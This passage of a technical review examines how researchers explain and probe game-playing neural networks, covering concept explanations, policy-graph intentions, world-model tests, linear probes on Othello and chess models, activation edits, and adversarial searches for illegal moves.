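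*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) starts from a list of concepts that matter to a player. In Connect 4, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. The concepts for this game include blocking an opponent's win, controlling the centre and making three in a row. Das and colleagues wrote a fixed sentence for each combination of concepts and trained a network to match sentences with moves. Given the board before and after a move, the network retrieves the closest sentence, for example that column 4 is a good choice because it gives control of the centre and makes three in a row. About 14% of the retrieved sentences for Connect 4 were wrong.

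Here too, the explanation describes what a move achieves in the game. A program that chose columns at random would receive the same explanation as an expert whenever it made the same move. Das and colleagues also used the retrieved concepts to give agents extra reward during training. That reward gave the agents a reason to learn to block wins, but it doesn't establish why an agent played a particular column.

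Their studies, with 75 people playing Connect 4 and 105 playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, measured how much the participants' own play improved and did not ask anyone to predict what the agent would do. In Connect 4, people who saw the concept explanations improved more than people who saw only the move or a numerical value for it. In Lunar Lander, the explanations helped significantly only after the team both removed the less urgent concepts and merged repeated advice. Explanations can teach people to play better without describing the agent's reasoning, just as a chess teacher can help a pupil by explaining why a grandmaster's move was strong without knowing what the grandmaster was thinking.

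A policy graph describes the agent's behaviour. In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) and *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues apply it to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. They simplify each position to a few facts, such as what the cook is holding, whether the pot is ready and where the partner is standing. From 1,500 recorded episodes, they count how often the agent takes each action in each simplified state and where the action leads. They use these counts to estimate both the agent's policy and how the game works.

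The observer then proposes a desire, defined as an action in a certain kind of state, for instance using the delivery counter while holding soup. The agent's "intention" in a state s is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

I(s) = Σ Pr(path) · Pr(desired action | last state of the path)

The sum covers all paths from s to a state where the desired action is possible, except those that fulfil the desire on the way. The observer also chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, and ignores any intention below it. With a low threshold, the observer can explain more of the agent's behaviour but also attributes more intentions that go unfulfilled.

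In one state, the agent held a dish in front of finished soup, but its intention to deliver was only 0.505. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues traced this to its partner, which stood near the dishes and often picked one up. The partner then could not get any soup and stopped cooking, so the agent often gave up its own delivery and let the partner deliver the soup instead. This useful finding about the pair's behaviour came entirely from counting.

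An intention in this sense is a forecast, which can be accurate whatever produces the behaviour. Taken literally, the formula has no time limit, so a cook that presses buttons at random would have an intention close to 1 because it would almost certainly deliver some soup eventually. The actual calculation drops very improbable paths, and the random agent that the team tested scored very poorly. The observer also chooses the simplified state, which includes the partner's position whether or not the agent pays attention to its partner. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous, and in one kitchen they found an agent that never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the proposed desires. They did not test the explanations on people.

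Dhami and Kersting (2025), in *Causal Explanations Over Time*, put the game and the agent's behaviour into one graph. Their example is a simple platform game in which Mario collects coins and power-ups and can defeat an enemy only if he has a power-up. The agent is scripted to get the power-up, run into the enemy, then head for the goal, with occasional deviations. They use statistical methods to turn 500 recorded games into graphs that connect variables about the agent, such as "targeting the enemy", with variables about the game, such as the score. One resulting explanation is that targeting the enemy has a positive effect on colliding with it and a negative effect on the score in the next time step.

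Dhami and Kersting assume, for their demonstration, that the arrows in these graphs are causal. Recorded play alone can't show whether they are. If Mario always chases the enemy after taking the power-up, the log looks the same whether the power-up triggers the chase or a timer does. But the agent is scripted, so its real decision rule is available, and comparing the explanation with the script would directly test whether the explanation is faithful. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such script to compare against.

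### Does the agent keep track of the position at all?

One can ask whether an agent's moves depend on a position at all before asking which position it perceived. This question matters most for models that receive only a list of past moves. In chess, the sequences e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 and Nf3 Nc6 e4 e5 lead to the same arrangement of pieces. A model that works out the position should allow the same continuations after both, but one that relies on familiar move sequences might not.

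*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two tests. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above some threshold. The tests allow the probabilities to differ between histories because a model of human play can infer from the opening how strong the players are.

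A variant of Connect 4 in which play continues until the columns are full shows why both tests are necessary and why checking only the next move is not enough. A program that ignores the board and always considers all seven columns playable will still make mostly legal moves, because each column holds six discs. Suppose the first five discs all go into column 1 in one game, and into columns 1 to 5 in another. Every column is still open in both games, so checking the next move cannot distinguish them. But playing two more discs in column 1 is legal only in the second game. The program accepts those moves in both games, so it fails the distinction test. It passes the compression test because it treats all histories alike. A program that treated every history as a new situation could pass the distinction test and fail the compression test.

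Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied the tests to two Othello networks, both of which nearly always predicted legal next moves. The one trained on randomly generated games passed almost perfectly, but the one trained on tournament games did far worse, likely because random games include many positions that good players avoid. The team also trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, where the state is the taxi's location. These networks nearly always gave valid directions, but when the team forced random detours at about 1% of turns, only about two thirds of one network's routes were valid.

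The 2025 random-label test by Vafa and colleagues also has two parts, measuring how similarly a network labels inputs that share a state and how differently it labels inputs that don't. In a simple game where a piece moves along a line of cells, the networks did well on short lines and worse on longer ones. They did poorly in Othello.

Both kinds of test avoid the main difficulty of inverse planning because they need no assumption about what the agent wants, but their results are averages over many histories. If a network fails the compression test, "it took the square to be empty" is a doubtful explanation of its moves in general, because the network may have no consistent view of the square. Even if it passes, it could have made any particular move for another reason.

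### What an illegal move reveals

An illegal move suggests that the player misread the board, but the rules of the game can leave more than one possible misreading. Suppose a chess model that sees only the list of moves writes "Ra4", meaning that a rook goes to a4, when its only rook is on a1 and its own pawn is on a2. The move would be legal if a2 were empty, so the model may have lost track of the pawn. It would also be legal if the rook were on h4 with a clear path along the row, so the model may instead have misplaced the rook.

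A model can also make an illegal move without misreading the position. It may be wrong about a rule, or it may have reproduced a sequence that is common in its training games. It may have selected a move for one piece but written the letter for another. Many programs also choose moves at random according to the model's probabilities, so they sometimes play an unlikely move. If a model gives illegal moves a total probability of 1% on each turn, about a third of games in which it moves 40 times will contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33).

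Sampling more moves from the same position can help separate these causes. A random slip should rarely recur. If the model perceives a2 as empty, it should also give some probability to moving the rook to a3, and almost none to advancing the pawn from a2, which is legal. If it perceives the rook as being on h4, it should give some probability to moving the rook to g4. Reaching the same position by a different order of moves is a further check. If the error disappears, it probably came from tracking the earlier moves and not from a mistaken rule.

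A chess model can represent the board incorrectly and still play a legal move, so researchers can look for hidden errors by searching for legal move sequences after which the model plays an illegal move. This search can find failures that rarely appear in ordinary games, but each illegal move still has several possible causes.

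## What does decoding the state from the network show?

When a chess model moves its rook from a1 to a4 through its own pawn on a2, it may have failed to represent the pawn, represented the rook on the wrong square or made some other error. Researchers can try to find out which by decoding the contents of a2 from the model's activations. A result of "empty" would support the missing-pawn explanation, and "white pawn" would count against it. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers built the decoder.

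### Training a probe

Researchers run the network on many recorded games and save its activations after each move. A separate program replays the games and records what is on every square. Using these records as labels, the researchers train a small classifier for each square, called a probe, to predict the square's contents from the activations, while keeping the network's weights fixed. They then measure the probes' accuracy on games left out of the training.

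The simplest probe is linear:

p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer (512 numbers in Othello-GPT), and W contains one weight per activation for each label. Multiplying and adding gives every label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(score) for each label by the sum of exp(score) over all labels. With only two activations, x = (2, 1), a probe for the Othello square e3 might work like this:

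| Label | Weights | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 |
| Yours | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 |
| Empty | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.09 |

The decoded state of e3 is "mine". If the opponent has a disc there, training changes the weights so that "yours" scores higher for these activations. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 raises the probability of "yours" from 0.24 to 0.89. After training on many positions, W combines the activations in the way that best predicts the true contents of e3.

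A nonlinear probe has a small layer of its own between the activations and the scores, so it can combine facts, such as that someone has just played d3 and that e3 held a white disc before.

### Othello and chess

Othello-GPT learned from 20 million randomly generated games. In *Emergent World Representations*, linear probes for black, white and empty got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, while nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. Nanda and colleagues instead labeled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", and their linear probes got 0.4% wrong on 1,000 held-out games. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same results, with errors falling from 9.2% in the first layer to 0.5% in the last, and linear probes succeeded even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

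The networks discussed so far had learned from random play, but in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks on 16 million chess games between people. The networks received the moves one character at a time, without the board or the rules, and more than 99% of the moves they produced were legal. Karvonen then trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which made 13 options. He trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others.

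The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, along with the result of the same procedure on a network with random weights.

| Network | Probe | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, *Emergent World Representations* | Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Othello, *Emergent World Representations* | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 74.6% |
| Othello, Nanda and colleagues | Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% | 37% |
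| Chess, 8 layers, Karvonen | Linear, 13 contents | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| Chess, 16 layers, Karvonen | Linear, 13 contents | 99.6% | 74.7% |

These accuracies are averages over all squares, and many squares are easy because at least half of a chessboard is empty in every position. An accuracy of 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four positions (64 × 0.004 ≈ 0.26). If errors were independent, about 77% of decoded boards would be right on all 64 squares, and at 98.3% accuracy only about a third would be. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, so the real proportions of fully correct boards may be higher. But a state explanation usually concerns one or two squares in a position where something went wrong, and a high average is weak evidence that those squares were decoded correctly.

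The results also depend on the training games. For an Othello network trained on tournament games, even the best nonlinear probes got 9.4% of squares wrong. Karvonen suspected the network had too few games to learn from, and his chess collection was about 120 times larger than the main set of human Othello games. His result shows that a network can learn to encode the board from human games, though chess differs from Othello in other ways.

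Karvonen also used probes to decode the players' skill, which is not part of the board state. The probes distinguished players with chess ratings below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on the untrained version.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then fed the same games to pairs of models, looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and measured how closely the mapped activations matched. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97% across pairs. They used this method instead of training a probe for each square, partly because probes can pick up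 spurious correlations.

They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided that the models learn the Othello board. It seems weaker to me as evidence about the current position, because two models could have similar activations just by tracking the last move or the number of moves played. The models in this comparison had also seen only 20,000 games. On random games, Bart and Mistral reached a similarity of 97.2%, even though Bart still chose illegal moves 32% of the time and Mistral 34%.

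### Poker

Kamel and colleagues trained a network on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, in which players combine their private cards with shared ones. According to their theory, the network should encode a probability distribution over the hands that the other players might hold, but they trained their probes to decode simpler information.

One target was hand rank, such as a pair or two pairs. A linear probe identified it correctly about 80% of the time and a nonlinear probe about 98%. Hand rank depends only on a player's own cards and the shared cards, so decoding it reveals nothing about beliefs. The other main target was equity, a player's chance of winning as estimated by simulation. With all the other players' private cards masked, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, which corresponds to about a third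 of the variation (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

Equity depends on the hidden cards, but it is a single number, so different beliefs about those cards can produce the same equity. In a game where the higher card wins, an agent holding a queen has a one-half chance of winning if it thinks its opponent is equally likely to have a king or a jack. The chance is the same if it thinks the opponent is equally likely to have a king or a ten.

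Kamel and colleagues describe three more direct tests of beliefs. Researchers could decode the odds of each hand an opponent might hold, follow the network's predictions from layer to layer, and edit the activations to see whether the betting changes. The paper reports no results for these tests. It also has no untrained network for comparison, which matters because the 98% for hand rank came from the network's earliest layer, using a probe that could do some computing of its own.

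### Is the probe working out the state itself?

The list of moves determines the Othello board, so a powerful enough probe could recover the board from a network that merely copied the list into its activations. Li and colleagues note that success with a very complex probe shows only that the input contained enough information and that the network did not destroy it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words from a language network's activations. For the control, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags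 minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe can also memorise most of the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the network encodes parts of speech. It also often labelled words ending in "s" within names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names, although the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected "name" and "plural" separately and combined them itself. An Othello probe could similarly combine a recent move with an old disc colour to work out a flip that the network had never computed.

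Random labels also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control, so the control rewards pure memorising and hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes received activations from an untrained network, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still recommends the method and treats low selectivity as a sign that one can't tell what the probe has exploited.

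The control has no obvious equivalent in a board game. One could give each possible last move a random label for the square e3, but Othello has only 60 moves, so even a linear probe might memorise all the labels. A good probe would then have low selectivity. If every position had its own random label instead, no probe could predict the labels in new games, so good and bad probes alike would have high selectivity.

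A better control for games may be to shuffle the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success from a language model's activations at different positions in its reasoning. Such a probe could score well by identifying the position and predicting its usual success rate. Shuffling the labels among activations from the same position preserves that rate but breaks any other connection between activations and labels. The real probes scored on average 0.28 and 0.26 higher than these controls for two models, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In Othello, one could shuffle the boards among games at the same move number. A probe could still learn that corners tend to be empty early on, but not what happened in a particular game.

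The Othello and chess researchers mainly used untrained networks for comparison. Random weights scramble the moves without erasing them, so probes on these networks still do better than guessing. Karvonen's probes were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the trained network. Their ability to memorise can hardly explain that gain, since he used the same kind of probe on both networks. The 37% accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' baseline probe is less informative. A probe that always answered "empty" would have been right about 53% of the time in the earlier Othello data, so their baseline probe seems to have learned very little.

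Researchers can also train a probe of the same kind directly on the input. From a list of Othello moves, a linear probe can decode exactly which squares are occupied, because a disc never leaves the board. If no player has had to pass, it can also decode who placed each disc, since Black makes the odd-numbered moves. It can't generally account for flips, which depend on the contents of several squares at once. Nanda and colleagues found that "empty" was already decodable with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step, which gathers information about earlier moves. So the ownership of the discs is the impressive part of a decoded Othello board, and a fair comparison would score it separately.

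### When is a decodable state a world model?

Li and colleagues define a world model in a way that addresses these concerns. In their equation, both the readout from the activations and the function that simplifies the world must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions. Without that limit, one could pick any readout and define the "world model" as whatever it produced.

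By their criteria, the ownership of Othello discs is plausibly both "learned" (no equally simple readout recovers it from the input) and "emergent" (none recovers it from the output). A linear readout of the moves can't track which discs have been flipped, and different boards can allow the same legal moves. Which squares are occupied is not "learned" in this sense. Kamel and colleagues did not report a probe on the raw cards for hand rank in poker, so it remains open whether the network learned anything that such a probe could not compute.

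The input and the activations can differ greatly in size, and a linear probe has more freedom when it has more numbers to use. Li and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing the network with a random function that turns the input into as many numbers as the network has activations. If a simple probe fails on the random function's numbers but succeeds on the network's, the network has probably done some real computation. Karvonen's comparison with an untrained network comes close to this test, because an untrained network is a natural choice for the random function.

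A world model can meet all these conditions and still have no effect on the output. Li and colleagues call it "causal" if its contents determine some aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if they determine the whole output. In one of their examples, the activations have two parts, one of which contains the world model, and the rest of the network uses only the other. A probe would decode the state perfectly, even though the network's output would not depend on the world model.

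Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model that learns to predict data well will inevitably have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. On the accounts they draw on, a variable represents something only if it also helps cause the model's behaviour in a way that explains its success. They discuss a further requirement, that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong, and training on the true state causes a problem for this requirement.

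### A probe trained on the truth

Because the labels come from the game engine, training penalises a probe whenever its output differs from the true board, even when the network's own representation of the board is wrong. Suppose an Othello network chooses its moves using an activation, u, that represents the disc on e3 as 1 if it is the network's own and −1 if it is the opponent's. The network updates u correctly except when the opponent flips e3 by a diagonal capture, which leaves u at 1. Another activation, v, is 1 just after such a capture and 0 otherwise, but the network never uses it to correct u.

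Among 1,000 test positions in which e3 is occupied, 100 come just after such a capture. A probe that outputs "mine" for positive scores and "yours" for negative ones could use either of these formulas:

| Score | Agrees with the true board | Agrees with what the network acts on |
|---|---|---|
| u | 900 | 1,000 |
| u − 2v | 1,000 | 900 |

Training favours the second formula because it matches every label. Yet that formula misdescribes the agent in exactly the 100 positions where a state explanation would be most useful. If the network made an illegal move in one of them because it represented e3 as its own, the probe would still give the correct owner, and an observer would wrongly rule out a misreading. Requiring a simple probe doesn't prevent this, since both formulas are linear, and a comparison with an untrained network wouldn't reveal it.

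Mismatches between the decoded and the true board are hard to interpret too. *Emergent World Representations* reports that nonlinear probes of moderate size were less accurate on squares that had changed very recently or a long time ago, and suggests that the network takes time to represent a change and later loses the information. But the probes may just be worse at decoding those squares, and their accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

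Because of the bias, an output of "empty" for a2 in the chess example is stronger evidence than an output of "white pawn". The probe has learned to recover the pawn from any trace of it, so it may output "white pawn" even if the model acted as if the square were empty. An output of "empty" goes against the probe's training, and a probe with 99.6% accuracy seldom makes an error on precisely the square that would explain the move. That output therefore supports the explanation that the model lost track of the pawn, though less strongly if a2 was unusually hard to decode in that position.

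### From presence to use

Probing supports one of the four claims about a perceived state, the claim of presence. If a simple probe is highly accurate, and much more accurate than the same probe on both an untrained network and the raw input, that is good evidence that the activations carry the information in an accessible form. The evidence also comes from the same run that produced the move, which is an advantage over asking the model about the position afterwards. However, it shows what the activations usually carry, so it is weaker evidence about a single square on a single move.

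Decoding the board from the network does not establish that the network uses it to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares could first be decoded correctly with the layer at which the network's top-ranked moves first matched the full set of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. The trends were similar when they used looser standards for a correct board. They suggest that late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, the network may rely on simpler cues than the whole board. On those turns, a probe could decode the whole board correctly even if the network had chosen its move without using it.

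## Does the agent use the state that can be decoded?

To find out whether a network uses the board that a probe can decode, researchers change that information inside the network and leave the input alone. If the network then predicts moves that suit the changed board, the information affects its moves.

### Editing one disc

An Othello game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on e4 and d5. Suppose Black opens with d3, which encloses the white disc on d4 and turns it black. White's only disc is now on e5, and its legal moves are c3, c5 and e3.

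White is to move, so the black disc on d5 is "yours" in the terms that suit Othello-GPT. A researcher can try to make the activations encode it as "mine", as if d5 held a white disc. On the altered board, c5 is illegal because it no longer encloses anything. d2 becomes legal because it encloses the discs on d3 and d4, and f3 becomes legal because it encloses the disc on e4. c3 and e3 stay legal.

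The edit uses the probe. Let h be the activations, w the probe's weights for "d5 is mine", and ‖w‖ the length of w. The edited activations are

h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

where α sets the strength of the edit. With only two activations, h might be (1, 2), the weights for "mine" (1, 0) and the weights for "yours" (0, 1). The scores are then 1 for "mine" and 2 for "yours". An edit with α = 2 changes h to (3, 2), and the probe's output becomes "mine". An edit with α = 0.5 gives (1.5, 2), which is too weak to change it.

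The evidence of use comes from the moves the network predicts after its remaining layers process the edited activations. The new probe output is not evidence of use, because the researcher built the edit from the probe's own weights. Researchers count a move as predicted if its probability exceeds a threshold, such as 1%. They then add the number of predicted moves that are illegal on the edited board to the number of legal moves the network missed.

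| Moves predicted after the edit | Errors for the edited board |
|---|---|
| c3, c5, e3 (no effect) | 3 |
| c3, c5, d2, e3 | 2 |
| c3, d2, e3, f3 | 0 |

No real game can reach this edited board, because Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white. A network that predicts d2 and f3 therefore can't be drawing on a memorized game with this position. It has to combine the changed disc with the rest of the board roughly according to the rules.

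### Edits to Othello networks

*Emergent World Representations* reported the first experiments of this kind, which shifted Othello-GPT's predictions towards the moves that were legal on the edited board. After Nanda and colleagues found the "mine" and "yours" labels, adding a vector was enough to produce this shift.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 held-out samples, changing the owner of a randomly chosen disc or removing the disc. They kept only changes that altered the set of legal moves. Their factorised probe, which has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, gives a different recipe for the edit. To turn d5 from "yours" into "mine", they change the matrix B by

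ΔB = r_d5 (f_mine − f_yours)ᵀ

and convert this into a change in the activations. The recipe takes away "yours" as it adds "mine", while the simple edit above only adds "mine". Both recipes left almost no errors, even when the team changed several squares at once. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself computes with such products.

The team tuned the edit for each sample by trying ten strengths, from 0.25 to 2.5 in steps of 0.25. This gave a hundred combinations for two squares and a thousand for three. The near-zero error counts therefore show that almost every position has some strength that works, which is a weaker result than one strength working in all of them. The baseline left the activations unchanged. Running the same search with a random direction would have shown how much the search itself contributes.

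Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, used a single strength throughout. They trained networks on mixtures of two games with the same board but different rules. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same starting position and test for legal moves as Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. If a move encloses three discs in a row, Othello flips all three and NoMidFlip leaves the middle one. In another variant, DelFlank, a player may place a disc next to any of their own, and enclosed discs disappear.

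The team trained separate board probes for each game and exchanged them. Edits to a position in one game worked nearly as well with the other game's probe directions as with its own. This might be expected for Othello and NoMidFlip, because their directions were very similar, with a cosine of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But the exchange also worked for Othello and DelFlank, whose directions had a cosine of only about 0.67.

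These networks seem to encode "this disc is mine" in a form that both games share, although the disc has different consequences in each. So the network must also carry something that determines which rules to apply. Chawla and colleagues looked for it in move sequences that are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip. Of the probability the network gave to next moves legal in only one of the two games, 48% went to Othello moves. Editing a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers in one direction raised this share to 68%, and editing them in the other direction cut it to 1%. The same kind of edit to another fifth-layer component had no effect.

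In a related experiment, the team added a vector for "this is NoMidFlip" at the fifth layer. The network predicted more moves that fit NoMidFlip, but probes decoded the NoMidFlip board about as accurately as before. So an edit can change the move without changing the decoded position, by changing which rules the network applies. When an edit changes a move, a researcher still has to check whether the edit changed the perceived state or the decision rule.

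Such a mechanism may matter only on rare moves. When Chawla and colleagues disabled the group of components, the probability the network gave to valid moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability it gave to moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. An average over ordinary positions would make these components look unimportant, even though they determine the moves in the few positions where the two games allow different moves.

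### Chess networks that play illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) reach a much more sceptical conclusion about chess. They trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training methods. Three collections contained random legal moves, and the other three contained games by people or chess engines. They trained half of the networks together with a linear board probe, which pushed those networks to make the board easy to decode.

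They call a network sound if its most probable next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. None of the 24 networks was sound, although those trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games.

Balogh and Jelasity had an attacker play White against the network, making only legal moves and trying to draw an illegal reply. Its most effective method was to choose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. This succeeded 97% of the time against a network trained on ten million random games. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in about 39% of games, but in 86% when each game began with 60 random moves.

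Another attack chose the legal move that maximised the probe's error in decoding the board. The hypothesis was that a network relying on the decoded board would reply illegally once that board was wrong. This attack succeeded in 54% of games against the network trained on ten million random games, compared with 67% for random moves by White. Balogh and Jelasity take the weakness of the board attack as a sign that the decoded board has little causal connection with the network's moves.

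These totals make the comparison with random moves look clearer than it is, because they include cases in which the network wrongly declared the game over, and other failures. If we count only illegal moves, the board attack succeeded in 13.4% of games against that network and random moves in 9.3%. The board attack also succeeded more often than random moves on 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games. It did so in shorter games, averaging 44 moves against 107 for random play, which matters because many of the networks broke down once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data.

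The board attack was still far weaker than the attack that searched directly for illegal replies, which made the same network play illegal moves in 44.5% of games. Some gap should be expected, because only the direct attack searched for the outcome being counted. The board attack also adds up the probe's errors over all 64 squares, and many of those errors may be on squares that don't affect the network's reply.

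### Were the illegal moves legal on the decoded board?

A more direct test is to check whether each illegal move the board attack produced would have been legal on the decoded board. If a move is illegal there too, the decoded board can't explain it.

Balogh and Jelasity report a ratio for each network but define it in two incompatible ways. In the table's caption, it is the share of illegal moves that were legal on the decoded board, but in the main text it is the share that were illegal there too. 22 of the 24 ratios are below 0.5, so the choice of definition reverses the result.

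Only the caption's definition fits their argument. They conclude from the low ratios that the attack did not succeed by misleading the probe, which follows if few of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. The probes' accuracy also supports the caption's definition. For one network trained on human games together with its probe, the probe's accuracy in ordinary games rounds to 100%, and the ratio is 0.023. A decoded board with almost no mistakes should make very few illegal moves look legal. Under the main text's definition, nearly 98% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board, which is hard to believe even if the attack made the probe less accurate.

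By the caption's definition, most illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board. For the network trained on the same human games without a joint probe, the ratio was 0.193, so the decoded board fails to explain about four in five illegal moves. Some of the remaining fifth might be coincidences. The probe for one of the weakest networks got about ten squares wrong per board, and with that many mistakes, some illegal moves will look legal by chance.

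This is good evidence against explaining those moves by the decoded board, but weaker evidence that the networks don't use a board they encode. Balogh and Jelasity trained their probes on the true board, so the decoded board can be right even where the network acted on a wrong one. They acknowledge this and suggest building probes that capture the board as the network represents it, rather than the true board. The most common errors also included attempts to move pieces that could not move, and a network could make these without misreading the board.

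Training a probe together with the network made the decoded board almost perfect on the larger collections of games, but the moves were hardly any more legal. Among networks trained on ten million random games to predict the next move, 99.86% of moves in test games were legal without the joint probe and 99.85% with it. If the network chose its moves from the information the probe reads, a more accurate board should have helped. The joint training may have made the network store a clean copy of the board that only the probe used.

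### Two gradients and the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity also calculated two gradients, the directions in which a small change to the activations would most increase an error. One was for the probe's error about the board, and the other was for the network's error in predicting the next move. The mean cosine between them ranged from 0 to 0.034 across the 24 networks. They infer that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activations.

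Such small cosines are weak evidence of independence. The activations have 768 dimensions, and in a space that large almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

1 / √768 ≈ 0.036

so a cosine of 0.034 is about what one random pair might give. An average over thousands of independent random pairs would be much closer to zero than that, so the larger averages may even reflect a slight real overlap between the tasks.

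Gradients can also be perpendicular when one task depends on the other. Suppose a network has encoded the board correctly and used it to work out that e5 and c5 are both legal. The next move in the training game is e5. The gradient for the move is then about raising e5 above c5, while the gradient for the board is about the squares where the probe's predictions are least certain. These directions need not match, even though the network needed the board to find the two moves.

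The layer that the probe reads may matter more. Balogh and Jelasity's probes all read the output of the last layer, when the network has already chosen its move and only has to turn the result into probabilities. A network could use information about the board in its middle layers and still have some of it, unused, in the last layer's output.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled names for the squares. They gave it a game in the ordinary names, rotated the activations at one layer, and checked whether it predicted the right moves in the scrambled names. A single rotation worked almost perfectly at any of the first seven layers. At the eighth and last layer, it worked well for the first move but got worse as the game went on. They explain that a change at the last layer can only rename the output, because no layers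 remain to process the change.

Balogh and Jelasity found that these networks break the rules and that a board decoded at the last layer explains few of the failures. They did not edit any activations, so they did not test directly whether changing the encoded board would change the move. It also remains open whether the networks use an encoded board in earlier layers.

### Beliefs that do not reach the action

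Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, did edit the activations, and the action hardly changed. They tested four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on frames from a cooperative gridworld where a character holds a lever to keep a gate open for a traveller. The character should let go once it has seen the traveller pass through. In some layouts the character can see the gate, and in others the gate is too far away.

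The team asked each model whether the character saw the traveller cross and whether the character should now release the lever. The belief is therefore the character's, as the model represents it. The model's "action" is a yes-or-no answer about what the character should do, since the model doesn't play the game itself.

Linear probes decoded the belief with 78–94% accuracy. Majumdar and colleagues then chose the 56 attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the input) with the most accurate probes. They shifted each head's output ten standard deviations along the probe's direction, first one way and then the other, and counted how many of the model's answers differed between the two shifts. They did the same with a probe trained on the action question. The table gives the results for 144 scenarios with one of the lever holders.

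| Model | Belief answers changed by the belief edit | Action answers changed by the belief edit | Action answers changed by the action edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4 | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 32% | 6% | 0% |

The belief edits affected answers about belief much more than answers about the action. Majumdar and colleagues call this a routing failure, meaning that the models encode the character's belief but don't use it to choose the action.

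The last column is a problem for this conclusion. If any edit of this kind can change the action answers, an edit along the action's own direction should, but it changed none in any model. The experiment therefore has no working positive control for the output that matters most. The belief edit may have left the action answers unchanged because the models ignore the belief, or because this method can't change those answers at all.

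Majumdar and colleagues reply that the same method substantially changed the accuracy of answers about pictures of simple objects, which shows that the edit itself works. Removing the belief direction also left the action answers almost unchanged, and none of twelve rewritten prompts made the models recommend actions that properly followed the belief. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model gave a similar result for this lever holder. These checks make a simple technical fault unlikely, but none shows that the edit could have changed the action answer.

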